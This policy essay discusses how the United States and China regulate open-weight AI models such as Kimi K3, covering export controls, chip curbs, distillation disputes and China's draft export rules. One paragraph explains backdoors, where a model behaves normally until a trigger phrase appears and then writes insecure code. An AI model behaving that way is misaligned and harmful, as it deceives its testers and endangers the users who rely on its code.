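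The emergency powers law also excludes most "informational materials" from the president's authority. Federal judges relied on this exclusion in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Supreme Court upheld a later Act of Congress against TikTok in 2025, largely because the app could give China data on millions of Americans. The same reasoning might justify a ban on Moonshot's own app, but it is less convincing for a copy of K3 that runs offline, because that copy sends Moonshot no data. Congress would probably need to cite another danger, such as a hidden flaw in the weights.

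Cotton warns of backdoors. A developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to write insecure code. Testers who did not know the phrase might never see the behaviour. This risk is a reasonable ground for keeping untrusted models out of weapons systems, but it does not show that K3 has a backdoor.

The government could also leave distillation to ordinary trade law. Just Security suggests that American developers complain to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing products. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court limited this power to physical goods, excluding data sent over the internet, so the commission could do little about downloaded models. Companies could still sue over fraud or trade secrets.

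### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. One such point is chips, which a developer needs in large numbers to train its next model. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November, while American developers were also clamping down on distillation. The restrictions cover some advanced computing outside China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026). They matter because Chinese developers have been using chips in other countries.

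Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, originally due in November, may not appear until 2027.

If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, defenders would gain about three months on average. This estimate assumes that Moonshot is two months behind the best closed models at each release, that closed models keep improving, and that nobody else publishes a better open model. The lag would then grow from two months to eight between six-monthly releases, for an average of five, and from two to fourteen between yearly releases, for an average of eight. In practice defenders might gain less, because other developers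 could publish in the meantime.

US chip controls may slow Moonshot's progress while giving it another reason to publish its models' weights. Webster notes that Chinese startups struggle to serve customers and train new models with the few chips they have. When they publish the weights, other companies can supply the computing power to run the models.

### Why China has favoured open weights

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang describe open weights as a way to compensate for this shortage. Developers around the world improve Chinese models at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to run them. This tuning could reduce Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia, although Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

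Open models also help China gain influence abroad. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and promises developing countries better access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, predicts that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. This may overstate the effect, since Singapore adapted a Chinese model for its own languages without adopting Chinese rules.

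Security is another reason for the policy. Chinese banks, government offices and military units can run a downloaded model offline and fine-tune it on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. The state could get the same advantages without a public release by obtaining the weights privately from a Chinese developer.

Companies have their own reasons for releasing open-weight models. Z.ai kept its leading model closed in 2024 but reversed that policy after DeepSeek-R1 became famous. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, says the company had to be open to enter the American market because Americans would not accept its API. Other companies have been less consistent. Alibaba sold the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through an API, then went back to publishing the weights of its top model with Qwen 3.8.

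### Chen Bing's three tiers

Chinese scholars have also warned that nobody can recall published weights. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed different rules for three kinds of open-source technology:

| Technology | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files information with the government |
| Strategic and frontier | The developer undergoes a security assessment and faces export controls |
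| Core technology affecting national security | In principle no release, or only a limited one under strict control |

K3 would probably belong in the middle tier, but developers could not apply Chen's categories without measurable limits. Chen's scheme was an academic proposal with no legal force. Another scholar, Huang Li, has suggested a more specific rule: a ban on publishing any model that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Because ordinary programming ability helps a model find such flaws, a strict version of this rule would ban many useful models.

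An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because few people have the computing power to run them and the United States already has better ones. The engineer underestimates how easily people can rent computing power or distil a smaller model. Z.ai also benefits if the government accepts the argument.

### From ministry talks to draft export rules

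China's Commerce Ministry had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai before K3 appeared. FDD, citing a Reuters report of 7 July, describes proposals for simple licences for weaker models and closer control of the strongest, whether open or closed. Officials also discussed harsher criminal penalties for people who distil Chinese models. Both governments thus wanted to protect their own companies from distillation, which developers in both countries use.

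On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment. The notice also required companies, with immediate effect, to register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for foreign use. This requirement applies until the final list replaces it.

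The registration form has fields for the recipient, the destination country and the intended use. These fields suit a contract between two companies better than a public download, because the developer does not know in advance who will download the model.

The ministry explained the draft in an interview with Xinhua, the state news agency. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster added details about training data, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

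| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sharing technology that is already open source | Outside the rules |
| Publishing restricted AI technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| Serving foreign users through an API, website or app | Outside the rules |
| Installing a restricted model on computers abroad | Needs a licence, but near-automatic on the company's own cloud |
| Exporting a large model trained on "core data", the state's most protected category | Banned |
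| Exporting AI technology that generates malicious code | Banned |

The draft is much more permissive than Chen's proposal, which would require a security assessment for frontier models. Under the draft, such a model could get a near-automatic licence unless it fell into a banned category. The draft's effect on models such as GLM-5.3 will depend on whether officials treat a general-purpose model that can write exploits as technology for generating malicious code.

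China and the United States have also chosen nearly opposite things to control. In June the US Commerce Department treated foreign use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export, while published weights remained outside its controls. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that China's draft covers the transfer of the model itself and leaves hosted services alone. The Chinese distinction fits the risks of open weights better, because a company can still monitor and withdraw a hosted service. But the near-automatic licence for open-source releases removes much of this advantage.

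By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to publish and license their models abroad, according to the state-affiliated account. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model than K3, on 4 November, so the new duty evidently did not prevent its release.

### Webster's case against predicting a crackdown

Graham Webster of Stanford University argued in August, before the draft rules, that observers should not assume China would soon close its models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had called for openness, but also for security and control. Webster reads the speech as evidence that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

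Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to act against open models for helping dissidents, although some observers expect it to. His reason is that China already checks users' identities and monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He considers cyberattacks a more plausible trigger. Even then, officials would weigh whether an attacker had the skill and computing power to use the model, and whether the attacker would be dangerous without it. If a model helped someone develop a biological weapon, the government could require developers to filter training data instead of banning all open releases.

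Webster also suggests that China can afford to wait because American developers will probably encounter new dangers first. This is the weakest part of his case, because a Chinese developer may publish a comparable model only months later, perhaps before anyone has understood the danger. The government cannot reverse such a release.

Later events have mostly supported him. Webster asked whether China would allow the release of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in British cyber tests, and its weights are public. But the House committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. A similar attack on Chinese banks might change Beijing's view of such releases much faster than test results would.

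### Safety, trade and national security

Officials in both countries often combine three concerns. One is safety, meaning what any user could do with a model, whoever made it. By this standard, the United States should worry as much about an American open model with K3's abilities as about K3. Safety is a reason to test every capable model, but not to ban models because of where they were made. China's proposed ban on exporting technology for malicious code also addresses safety, but it is incomplete if Chinese criminals can still get the technology at home.

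Trade concerns are about which companies earn money and who sets technical standards. American developers want to stop rivals from copying their models and undercutting their prices. China wants foreign customers, and may later want to charge them more. These aims can be legitimate, but low prices are not a safety risk. Just Security warns against using national security powers to settle commercial disputes over intellectual property. If the US government does so, China will have more reason to regard American safety proposals as protectionism.

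The United States' national security concern is hidden flaws in software for its armed forces, while China's is that an American company could cut off an essential service. Limits on government purchases directly address the American concern. They are easier to defend than a general ban because the government does not have to prove that a model is dangerous for every private use.

Chip controls protect the American lead over China and may also improve safety, because they slow the development of Chinese models that criminals might use. An official who cared only about safety might therefore support them, so one cannot always infer a government's motive from its choice of policy.

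### What one country can achieve alone

The United States can test its own developers' models, protect its agencies and slow Chinese training, but it cannot prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights on a Chinese website. The best open model would still be Chinese if American developers alone stopped releasing open models.

China could do more to delay the spread of the strongest open weights, but the delay might be short. According to Raschka's figures for 3 December, open weights would have been about 84 days further behind closed models without the Chinese models that were ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The delay could be longer if American developers rely on Chinese research, or shorter if customers who lost access to Chinese models invested in American ones.

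If the United States and China cooperated, neither country's restrictions would mainly benefit developers in the other. MacCarthy recommends narrow technical agreements on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and notes that the two governments already cooperate against online child abuse and fraud. He also thinks that the United States gives up leverage when it exempts open models from safety reviews, because China then doesn't need to negotiate for access to the American market.

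Hedlin adds that both countries should have strong open models before they agree on limits. If Chinese models were the only ones capable enough for the limits to apply, China could see the agreement as an attempt to damage its industry. This is a reasonable point about negotiation, but building more powerful open models first would increase the risk the agreement was meant to reduce. The United States could instead begin by sharing methods for testing models and making their safeguards harder to remove, which Hedlin also recommends. Those methods would help Chinese developers make safer releases even if the two governments never agreed on which models to withhold.
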